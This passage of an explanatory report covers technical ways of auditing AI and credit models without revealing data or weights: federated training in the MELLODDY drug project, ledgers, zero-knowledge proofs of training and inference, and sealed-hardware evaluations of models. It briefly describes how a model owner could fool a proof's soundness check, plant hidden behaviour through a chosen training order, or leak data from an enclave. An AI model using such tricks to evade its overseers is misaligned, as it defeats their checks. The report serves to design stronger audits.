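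In the standard method the server learns this sum. The drug companies didn't want Owkin's server to learn even that, so they added another mask, known to all of them but not to the server. If that mask is 20, the companies send 38, 15 and 14. The server adds these up to 67 and returns the result. Each company subtracts three times 20 and gets 7. The real system did this for a very large number of weights, with new random masks in every round. To save time, the companies sent only a random selection of the weights in each round, using a shared secret so that they all picked the same ones.

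The small example shows two limits of secure aggregation. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract them from 7 and find that C's was 4. With ten companies, nine would have to conspire to find the tenth's. And if C loses its connection after the masks are set, the server is left with 18 and −5, which add up to 13 instead of the true 3 because C's masks are missing. The standard method includes a step to repair this, but MELLODDY dropped it and required all ten companies to take part in every round.

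That requirement also stopped the remaining companies from working out which molecules had been in a departing company's data by comparing the model before and after that company left. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract under which companies may join or leave only in groups.

They assumed that every company would follow the protocol, even if it was curious about its rivals. They argued that a company that sabotaged the model with bad data would probably hurt its own predictions more than anyone else's. This may be true of ten companies that all want a good model, but it doesn't protect against honest mistakes. Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, so the partners couldn't easily work out whose data was responsible if the shared trunk got worse, or how much each company deserved if the group ever sold the model.

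### What the companies gained

All ten companies got better models than they had trained alone. Oldenhof and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the distance between a company's own model and a perfect one. By this measure, the joint models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% better at predicting the strength of an effect. They could also make confident predictions for about 10% more of the new kinds of molecules.

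A later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, calls these improvements modest. It reports that the companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 at sorting molecules. Closing 4% of the remaining distance to 1 would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71. The gains were markedly higher for assays on safety and on how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data continued to improve results, but with diminishing returns.

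The third and largest run cost $1.189 million in computing for 219 training plans, or about $5,400 each. A plan usually needed around 20 passes through the data, and each pass took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, so a plan could take from a day and a half to almost eleven days. Sending updates back and forth took up much of that time.

The published test scores belong to slightly different models from the ones the companies kept. The companies first tuned their models on 60% of the data, then retrained the best designs on 80% and tested them on the remaining 20%. They trained the final models on all the data, which left nothing to test them on. Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that the final models would be at least as good as the tested ones, which is reasonable because they were trained on more examples. A ledger would make the difference clear if it recorded each score with the hash of the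 tested model.

### Did the project need a ledger?

MELLODDY's first run used a ledger. VentureBeat reported that it was a private blockchain with copies spread across the drug companies, and in May 2021 Owkin still described the project as running on Hyperledger Fabric. The ledger stored permissions, access history and each training step, but none of the underlying data.

It is not clear whether the final run still worked this way. Oldenhof and colleagues write that the orchestrator, which hands out tasks and enforces permissions, could run either centrally or on a distributed ledger, but they don't specify which the project used at the end. In August 2022, three months after the project finished, Owkin wrote in *Federated learning* (2022) that it had come to think blockchain coordination was better suited to simulations, and that a central orchestrator worked better in real healthcare projects.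 This makes a central orchestrator plausible for the last run but does not confirm it. In either case, a single central server added up the updates, so the ledger could only have coordinated and recorded the work.

Substra, the open-source project underneath Owkin's platform, has since dropped its ledger option, archiving the component in February 2024, as its *hlf-k8s* page shows. Substra's orchestrator can keep its records in Postgres, an ordinary database. Development of Fabric has also slowed. A quarterly report from its maintainers, LF Decentralized Trust's *2025 Q4 Hyperledger Fabric* (2025), describes it as "largely in maintenance mode".

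Owkin gave two reasons for the change, both from its work with hospitals. In HealthChain, a project it started with four French hospitals in 2018, it found that a strong contract between them made the blockchain redundant. The hospitals' firewalls also admitted only approved addresses, so direct connections between all members would have been hard to set up. Linking ten members directly to one another takes 45 connections, compared with ten through a central server.

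The practical reason applies to banks and drug companies too, but the argument about contracts may not. Owkin itself had written a year earlier that hospitals compete much less than drug companies and generally trust one another. Still, Owkin had been promoting its ledger to customers, so its decision to drop the idea deserves some weight.

If the vendor kept all the records in its own database instead of a shared ledger, it could backdate a licence, delete a failed test, or show one history to the bank and another to the regulator. A contract could forbid this, but the other parties would have to detect a breach before they could sue. They could detect one without a full ledger if the database issued signed receipts like CCF's. If the vendor deleted a failed test, for example, the auditor's receipt for it would no longer match the vendor's records.

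A sole operator could still refuse to accept an entry or shut the service down. No single member has that power when several run the ledger together. According to LF Decentralized Trust, version 3.0 of Fabric lets various members help order the entries, so nobody has to trust any single organisation.

Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025) describe a middle way in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, where a central server runs the training and a ledger alongside it keeps the audit trail. They consider this well suited to groups that already trust each other but have to satisfy a regulator. It is simple to build, but the training still stops if the central server fails.

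For the bank and its partners, a database run by the auditor would probably be enough, as long as every member kept its own signed receipts. The vendor should not run it, because the vendor is the company under examination. A joint ledger is worth the extra effort if the two bureaus can't agree on an operator they both trust.

### False entries

A ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones. The vendor could train the credit model on records it had no right to use, register a different dataset, and still produce a valid signature and receipt. An overseer might even find the false entry more convincing because the record is tamper-proof.

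One response is to have another party confirm each entry. In the marketplace that Somy and colleagues designed, data owners split their data among several cloud companies, which then train a model on it. Each cloud company records a hash of the data it received, and the data owner compares this with a hash of what it sent. Training can start only when the two match. A bureau could check the repayment records it delivers to the vendor in the same way, because it has its own copy.

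This would catch a vendor that altered the records after receiving them and registered the altered file, but not one that registered the right file and trained the model on other data, since the bureau does not see the training. To detect that, an overseer needs evidence about the training run itself, such as a cryptographic proof or a run inside sealed hardware.

Somy and colleagues also expect a permanent record to encourage honesty, because it provides evidence of wrongdoing. A company that has signed and dated a false statement can't quietly correct it when a dispute begins. But the record deters lying only if the truth is likely to come out some other way, such as through a lawsuit or an employee who talks. MELLODDY's members had a better reason to be honest, since bad data would have spoiled their own models. The vendor has no such reason, because lying about a licence would save it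 money without making the credit model less accurate.

Test scores are easier to protect. A vendor's grade for its own model is weak evidence, but the bank has thousands of past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. It could run version 4 on those loans and record the error rate itself. The vendor would never see the loans, and the bank would have no motive to understate the error rate.

MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, works on this principle. Developers send their model to hospitals, and each hospital runs it on its own patients' data and returns only the scores. The developers learn how the model performs on many different groups of patients, but they have to send out a working copy of it, so the risk moves from the owner of the data to the owner of the model. The bank's vendor already accepts some of that risk if its software runs on the bank's computers. If the bank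 only sends applications to the vendor's server, the vendor accepts none, but the bank would have to reveal its past loans to run the test.

### Joint training after MELLODDY

MELLODDY's partners planned to offer their platform to the rest of the industry for a fee. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report to the EU, gave 2023 as the expected start. Drug companies have since continued to train models together, though not always on the same terms. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes two examples.

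The drug company Eli Lilly lets other firms use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab. In return, they allow Lilly to train the models on their data, which stays with them. Lilly alone supplies both the models and the service, whereas MELLODDY's ten members all had a say in their platform. A small firm gets access to tools it could not have built, but it depends on a much larger company that may be a competitor. Independent records of what Lilly's models learned from each firm's data would be more valuable here than they were among MELLODDY's ten roughly equal partners.

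The other project, FAITE, is running a pilot with five drug companies on antibodies and similar medicines. The companies measure these medicines under different conditions and store the results in different formats. Marti Head of Amgen, one of the five, says this limits how well a model works from one organisation to the next. MELLODDY reduced the problem with its common manual and shared preparation software. A ledger can't solve it, because comparing two hashes doesn't show whether the files measure the same thing. Banks would have the same problem if one counted a loan as defaulted after 30 days without payment and another after 90.

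Some information is also less secret than companies assume. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes an earlier European project, eTRANSAFE, in which drug companies shared the results of more than 10,000 safety studies with one another. Safety findings help every company avoid the same failures, and they reveal less about which drugs a company hopes to sell. Before building a system to hide everything, partners could sort their data by how much harm each part would do in a rival's hands. The bureaus might be able to share the definition of a missed payment, or known errors in their files, without harming either one.

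## Proving compliance cryptographically without showing the data

A ledger can show that the vendor registered the bureaus' dataset on a certain day, but not that the vendor trained the credit model on it. An auditor could find out by repeating the training, but that would require the records, which the vendor has no right to hand over. Supporters of cryptographic proofs think an auditor can check a claim about data without seeing the data or trusting the company that makes the claim.

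Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that both sides would have to trust an outside auditor with trade secrets, and that often no such auditor exists. Several parties can instead compute jointly on data that each keeps hidden, but the versions of this method that withstand cheating require exchanging enormous amounts of data. The paper's rough estimate for training one eight-layer image network is up to five petabytes, which would cost $450,000 in network fees. With a cryptographic proof, the model owner does the heavy computation once, and anyone can check the result later.

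### What a commitment and a proof guarantee

The vendor starts by publishing a commitment to its training data. A commitment is binding if the vendor cannot later pass off a different dataset as the one it committed to. It is hiding if nobody can work out the data from the published value.

A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding. If a record contains only a borrower's account number and the word "paid" or "missed", anyone who knows the account number can hash both versions and see which matches. A commitment c = Com(m; r) prevents this by combining the record m with a secret random number r. The vendor reveals r only if it has to open the commitment.

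Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, express the claim "this data produced this model" as three conditions:

C_D = Com(D; ρ),  C_M = Com(M; r),  M = Train(D)

The dataset D, the model M and the random numbers ρ and r stay secret. The overseer knows only the two commitments, C_D and C_M, and the training algorithm. The first two conditions fix which data and which model the claim is about, and the third requires that running the algorithm on that data produces that model.

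A proof of this claim needs three properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the overseer accepts. Soundness means the vendor has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means the overseer learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

To build the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations in whole numbers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give one for rounded division. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the owner shows that 2a + c = 2c·b + r, where the remainder r is at least 0 and less than 2c. For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39 and r must be less than 10. An answer of 3 leaves a remainder of 9, which is allowed. Answers of 4 and 2 fail because they would leave remainders of −1 and 19.

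The software then encodes the equations as polynomials, and the overseer tests these at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the points are chosen from a set far larger than d, a false calculation will almost certainly fail the test. The overseer can therefore check in milliseconds a proof that took the owner minutes to produce.

The numbers in these equations wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. An equation can therefore hold in this arithmetic but be false in ordinary arithmetic. Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier proofs of training and of model outputs had soundness gaps. In their example, a cheating owner uses the wraparound to reverse a comparison, so a decision tree that honest training would have rejected passes the check. They close the gap by also proving that every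 number stays within its proper range.

Some proof systems also begin with a secret random value that must be destroyed, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. ZkAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can reuse a public set-up to which more than 75 participants contributed. The set-up is safe if even one of them was honest.

### ZkAudit step by step

ZkAudit has a training stage and a question stage. In the training stage, the model owner does the following:

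1. It commits to every training record, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. It takes the order in which the model will see the records from a public source of random numbers. An owner who could pick the order might plant hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs.
3. It trains the model one batch of records at a time, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed records.
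4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the question stage, the overseer sends the owner a function F to compute on the data, the weights or both. The owner runs F and publishes the answer, with a proof that it ran F on the data and weights it had already committed to.

The paper tried four kinds of question:

| Question | Tested on | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|
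| Does the model rank an item lower than users would expect? | A film recommender | $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points, $10.59 within 1 point |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | The same recommender | $8,456, including two proved training runs |
| Does any training image resemble a copyright holder's work? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
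| How are demographic groups represented in the data? | The same photographs, as a stand-in | $108 |

The models were small. The film recommender learned from about 900,000 ratings. The image classifier, MobileNet v2, has about 3.5 million parameters (weights), and the researchers fine-tuned it to recognise skin diseases, flowers and cars. Accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

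Proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on how precisely the system stored the numbers. The recommender needed 3 to 24 seconds per example. The researchers trained the models in full without generating proofs for the whole runs, then estimated what those proofs would cost at cloud prices. The estimate was at least $282 for an image model within one percentage point of normal accuracy.

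They also point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of what a large American company pays on average for its financial audit. The comparison makes the method look cheaper than it is, because a financial audit covers a whole company, while this audit answered one question about a film recommender.

### What proofs of training cost now

ZKBoost is the more relevant system for a lender. It proves the training of XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Financial firms use XGBoost heavily, especially to detect fraud, and the vendor's credit model could well be built with it.

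Melissaris and colleagues save time by checking the finished trees instead of proving how the program built them. The proof traces every training record down each tree to its endpoint, then adds up the remaining errors from the bottom of the tree to the top. It uses these totals to confirm that each branch uses the best available test, such as whether a borrower has missed more than two payments.

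Proving the training of 100 trees on records of about 30,000 credit card customers took 22 minutes over a fast local connection and 38 minutes over a slower, long-distance one. A dataset of 569 breast cancer patients took nearly as long, at 19 and 32 minutes, so proving time grew much more slowly than the number of records. The largest dataset, on forest cover, took 53 and 93 minutes. Every run used a single processor thread, and the trees' accuracy was within 1% of ordinary XGBoost's.

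The drawback is that the auditor's computer has to take part throughout. In the credit card test, it exchanged 61 gigabytes with the vendor's computer. The result also convinces only that auditor, so the bank and the two bureaus would each have to run their own session or trust the auditor.

Training is much harder to prove for neural networks. Among the earlier training proofs listed in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest model is an image network with 10.1 million parameters, while language models have billions. A system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of that network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

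Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how well the finished model does on a test, which is easier. Despite the paper's title, their system doesn't prove how the model learned or from what data. The owner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. The same method can compare a model's errors on two groups of borrowers while keeping the weights secret. But the auditor has to give the owner its questions, so it can't use them again as a surprise. The published times are sums of separately measured parts, not timings of complete proofs.

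### What it costs to prove a single answer

A proof of a single answer shows that a particular committed model produced it. This would help a rejected loan applicant who suspects that the bank used a different model, or none.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a case much like this one, in which a financial institution proves to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. On an ordinary workstation, proving a score took 0.74 seconds for a small neural network for credit data and about 0.6 seconds for a simpler statistical model. The simpler model can calculate a score without a proof in 4.7 millionths of a second, so the proof took more than 100,000 times as long, but it is still quick enough for a dispute over one loan.

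For a stream of decisions, the owner can prove a sample instead of every decision. Proving one in a thousand cut the average proving time to about 1.5 milliseconds per decision, roughly 1/400 of the time needed to prove them all. A sample this small would probably expose a vendor that swapped models for one decision in every hundred, because about ten of the thousand proofs from a million decisions would cover swapped ones, but it would almost certainly miss a single manipulated loan.

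Allen and colleagues describe a lending business, Qiro, that already attaches such proofs to its credit-risk scores so investors can confirm which model produced them.

Proofs for language models have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proving took 40 to 64 times less time than with zkLLM, per parameter and per token (a short piece of text). Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took a minute and a half on one graphics processor and cost about six cents.

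Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg calculates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one processor. By default, each proof takes a passage of 1,024 tokens as input and checks only the next token, so this figure is not the speed at which FlashProve certifies whole replies. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the extra work at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally.

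The measurements compare as follows:

| What the owner proves | Size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step on one image (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | 3.5 million parameters | 48–328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| One training step, Kaizen (listed by Liang and colleagues) | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| A whole XGBoost training run (Melissaris and colleagues) | 100 trees, about 30,000 customers | 22–38 minutes | The auditor takes part throughout |
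| One credit score (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 7,800 parameters | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| A test score on 512 tokens (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, estimated | Under 0.5 seconds |
| 4,096 tokens, weights not hidden (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| One token after a 1,024-token passage, FlashProve (reported by Solberg) | 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Not reported |

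On these figures, proofs of training are practical for decision trees on tens of thousands of records. For neural networks, they are practical only for short fine-tuning runs on models with up to a few million parameters. Proofs of a single answer are practical for occasional checks on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they still require too much computation to attach to every reply of a busy service.

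Nearly all of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's whole-number version of its 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. With a credit model, a borrower could score just above the bank's cut-off in one version and just below it in the other. The vendor should either make its real decisions with the version it can prove or show the bank how often the two versions disagree.

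### Did the vendor use a barred source?

Suppose the regulator has barred lenders from using records that a data broker collected unlawfully. The vendor says none of those records went into the credit model, and the bank wants proof.

With a system like ZkAudit or ZKBoost, the vendor would commit to its training records, each with a label naming its source. It would then prove that training on those records produced the credit model's weights. The regulator would ask how many of the committed records have a label on the barred list, and the vendor would answer zero, with a proof that the count is correct. The bank and the regulator would see none of the bureaus' records.

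This version of the question is too weak because the vendor wrote the labels. The vendor could mark the broker's records as coming from a bureau, and the proof would still pass.

The regulator might instead obtain the broker's file and ask whether any training record matches a record in it. ZkAudit checks for copyrighted work this way, which makes sense for photographs but works badly for loans, because the same missed payment can legitimately appear in both a bureau's file and the broker's. A match would therefore not prove that the training record came from the broker, and the vendor could avoid a match by altering a few digits.

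It would be better to prove that every training record comes from an approved source. Each bureau would digitally sign the records it delivers, and the proof would check that every committed record carries a valid signature from one of the two bureaus. The vendor can't forge these signatures, so it couldn't pass off the broker's records as a bureau's. Allen and colleagues note that signing requires the data supplier to install extra software. Checking every signature would also make the proof require more computation. The bureaus have a good reason to agree, because the same check would show that the vendor used their records only in the models it declared. For language models, *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes proofs of which dataset a model was trained on.

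If the proofs pass, the bank knows that the committed weights came from running the stated training algorithm on the committed records, and that a bureau signed each record. The records could still be false, because a bureau's signature would be valid even if it had wrongly recorded a year of payments as missed. Allen and colleagues say that a system that proves where data came from cannot prove that the source was right. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data is valid, and that ZkAudit does not protect against someone who deliberately corrupts the training data.

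The bank also doesn't know whether the records are complete. Before committing, the vendor could have dropped every borrower from one region, or every loan that made an earlier version of the model look bad. If each bureau published a commitment to its full delivery, the regulator could ask how many of those records the vendor had left out of the training data.

Barred data can also influence a model without being part of the training run. The vendor might have used the broker's records to decide how many trees to build, or to train an earlier model whose predictions then filled gaps in the bureaus' files. A bureau's signature would expose altered records, but the proof would not show how the vendor chose its settings. If training started from a public model, the proof also doesn't cover the data behind that model. The regulator would have to define "used" precisely and rely on staff interviews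 and internal records for what the proof doesn't cover.

The proof covers the committed model, which may not be the one the vendor runs. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Proofs of individual decisions narrow it, but only for the decisions they cover.

### Speed, architecture and the choice of question

Critics are right that proofs are too slow for training large models. Kaizen's proving time per step grows with the size of the model, and a long training run would take years to prove even if it didn't. Running the training inside sealed hardware adds far less work, but the overseer has to trust the manufacturer. An overseer seldom needs a proof of everything, though. It can ask for proofs of a sample of decisions, of one disputed decision, or of a test score. An owner that fine-tunes a public model can freeze most of the weights and prove updates only to the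 rest. Many of the models used for loan decisions are small enough to prove in full today.

A second complaint is that these systems reveal the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts. ZkAudit hides the weights but not the architecture, and Allen and colleagues report that many other systems do the same. Systems that can hide the architecture are slower, because much of the recent gain in speed comes from tailoring the proof to a known structure. ZKBoost hides part of the structure by filling out every tree with dummy branches. The auditor can't see the shape of the trees but does learn their number, their maximum depth and the number of training records.

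How much this matters depends on the owner. A vendor that uses standard XGBoost reveals very little, since its advantage lies in the data. A language-model developer with an unpublished design might reveal a lot, and would probably accept a slower proof or show the design to one auditor bound to secrecy.

The hardest problem is choosing what to prove, because better engineering is likely to improve speed and privacy but not this choice. A proof covers only the exact condition it was written for, so "Does the model treat applicants fairly?" has to become a formula, such as the difference between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants refused. Another reasonable formula, such as the difference in average loan size, might give the opposite result. If the vendor chooses the formula, it can choose one that its model passes.

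Commitments partly solve this because they fix the data and weights in advance, so the overseer can choose its question afterwards and ask another if the first answer looks odd. But the owner still has to agree to each question. As Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge, ZkAudit could also compute the function "print out the training data", and no owner would agree to that. Less obvious questions can also expose confidential data. If the bank asked for the number of missed payments by borrowers in a postcode where only one borrower lives, the answer would reveal how many payments that person had missed, even though the proof itself would reveal nothing.

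The vendor's contract with the bank could therefore list the questions the vendor must answer, let the auditor add new ones, and let the bureaus refuse any that would expose a borrower or a trade secret. But such a list doesn't help an auditor look for errors that nobody has anticipated.

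## Running tests inside sealed hardware

Sealed hardware lets an auditor run an ordinary test program on the vendor's real model, whereas a cryptographic proof requires the auditor to turn its question into a formula. Supporters say that two companies that distrust each other can both send their secrets to a machine that neither can look into, and that the machine will release only the output they agreed beforehand to release.

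*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a sealed machine whose program accepts two balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the machine is running exactly that program before sending their balances. The vendor and its auditor could do the same with the credit model and the auditor's invented loan applications. The program would report only the share of sound borrowers that the model refused.

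The sealed machine is a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. The check that both sides make before sending anything is attestation.

### How attestation works

Suppose the auditor rents an enclave from a cloud company. The test then takes seven steps, based on the procedures that Trask and colleagues and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe:

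1. **Load.** The cloud company's computer starts the enclave and loads the agreed software. The chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. **Measure.** Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The resulting hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the basic start-up code to the test program, so a change to any layer changes a measurement.
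3. **Sign.** The chip signs the measurements with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the chip's public key. Without the certificate, the signature would prove only that somebody's key had signed the report.
4. **Check.** The vendor and the auditor each request a signed report. Each includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can answer with an old report. They then compare the measurements with the ones they expect.
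5. **Release the keys.** The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The vendor encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
6. **Run.** The enclave decrypts the model and the test and runs them in a closed-off area, where faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the rest of the software.
7. **Publish.** The enclave releases the agreed result with another signed report, which ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. Then it shuts down.

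The auditor gains one privilege by renting the enclave, which is that it can switch the machine off.

Step 4 works only if both sides know what the measurements should be. A hash doesn't reveal which program produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and calculate the expected measurement. An auditor who lacks the skills can rely on somebody else's rebuild, and one honest rebuilder who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

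The program could still leak the data. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a program can destroy confidentiality by sending everything to another server, without breaking the chip's encryption. Both sides therefore need to read the program before they approve it, but parts of it may be secret too, such as the developer's code for running the model or the auditor's scoring code.

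Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would contain basic operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. The auditor would then know that the hidden code can't pass on the test questions, even without knowing what it calculates.

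### Three trials

OpenMined, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the AI developer Anthropic tried the approach in 2024 without risking any real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

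Each side first offered a mock version of its asset, in the same format but with invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real assets. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot tested the approval process, so it gave no meaningful score for the model. It also did not hide the model's architecture.

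*Attestable Audits* provides actual measurements. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They used 500 prompts from each of three public tests. MMLU asks multiple-choice knowledge questions, XSum asks for summaries of documents, and ToxicChat contains prompts that may provoke abusive replies. The enclave had no graphics chip and little memory, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each weight in four bits. They then compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave, and with the uncompressed model on a graphics chip:

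| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference, out of 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

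The enclave itself barely affected the answers. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the compression and to a limit on how much text the model could read at once. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The figure they give, 21.7 times, is for ordinary processors outside an enclave.

Their design also lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular full-sized one, so a test of the small version can substitute for a test of the large one. The 7.5-point gap on the knowledge questions suggests this substitute can be imprecise. If the developer later runs the model in an enclave, each reply can carry a signed report linking the reply to the audited model and its score.

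In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners ran a trial using real confidential material from both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave used an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud.

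In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind says that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and that Google couldn't see their prompts. OpenMined, whose software handled the approvals, adds that Google couldn't see the model's responses either. For AVERI's test, access worked as follows:

| Item | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
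| Model weights | Could see | Could not see |
| Test prompts | Could not see | Could see |
| Model's responses | Could not see | Could see |
| Google's code for running the model | Could see | Could not inspect all of it |

In the general design, only summary figures leave the enclave. In this test, AVERI's staff themselves graded the responses, so the responses also left. That does little harm when the prompts are invented, but with real loan applications, the parties would need to agree on who may read each decision.

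AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intends. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with public components would have been too much work for the project, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting everything. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. The prompts were probably still safer than on Google's ordinary servers.

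The technical report, whose authors all belong to organisations that took part in the trial, gives no scores or number of prompts. It cites Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the extra computing work but doesn't report a measurement from the trial.

A test on a much larger model suggests that Nvidia's figure is roughly right for ordinary use but too low for deeper inspection. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 chips. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the model took 6.7% longer in ordinary use than it did without the sealing, and 33% longer with a tool attached that copies out its internal calculations. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells this kind of hosting.

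They attribute the difference to the encrypted link between the processor and the graphics chips. A model normally needs few messages over this link because the graphics chips replay a recorded sequence of operations for each token. The inspection tool doesn't work with the recording, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions over the link. Even so, an auditor could study a model's internals without receiving its weights, using about a third more computing time. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than speed.

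### Combining several parties' checks

Each of these trials tested one model with one set of questions. The bank's case involves secrets from the vendor, the auditor, the bank and both bureaus. A separate procedure for every combination would mean repeating the legal and technical work each time.

*Cove* (2026) offers reusable building blocks. Each is a computation that runs inside an enclave and produces a signed report, and the parties can join several into a longer procedure. The paper describes three uses: running confidential tests, getting replies from a model whose abilities an earlier test has certified, and letting two parties check the abilities of each other's models. Its open-source version runs on Intel's enclaves and has run a confidential test from start to finish.

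The bank and its partners could use three enclaves. The first would receive both bureaus' records, train the credit model, send the encrypted weights to the vendor and publish a hash of them. The second would test the model on the auditor's invented applications, and the third on the bank's past loans. If the same hash appeared in all three reports, the bank would know, without seeing any of the bureaus' records, that the model trained on them was the one that passed both tests. The vendor could also train large neural networks this way.

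When several companies' programs run in one enclave, they also need protection from one another. The Cocos AI platform can attest to a list of the participating datasets and programs. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), such a list doesn't control how data moves between the programs or prevent them from jointly leaking it. 2cVM adds rules, which every party can verify, on how programs may interact and which data they may release. The bureaus, for example, could forbid any program that reads their records from releasing anything except the encrypted weights.

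### A language model as the examiner

A language model inside an enclave could read confidential documents and report only agreed kinds of findings. Google already runs a related system for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how an open language model inside an enclave analyses the app's usage data. Google has published the software so that outsiders can check its privacy claims.

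Before an audit, the vendor and the auditor would sign a plan specifying the documents, the exact instructions for the model and the answers that may leave the enclave. One instruction might be to read every data licence and decide whether any forbids using the records for business loans. An ordinary program, separate from the model, would then block any output except "yes" or "no".

This limit holds even if the model behaves badly, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. But the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million (2²⁰), so the plan should also limit how many questions the auditor may ask about the same documents.

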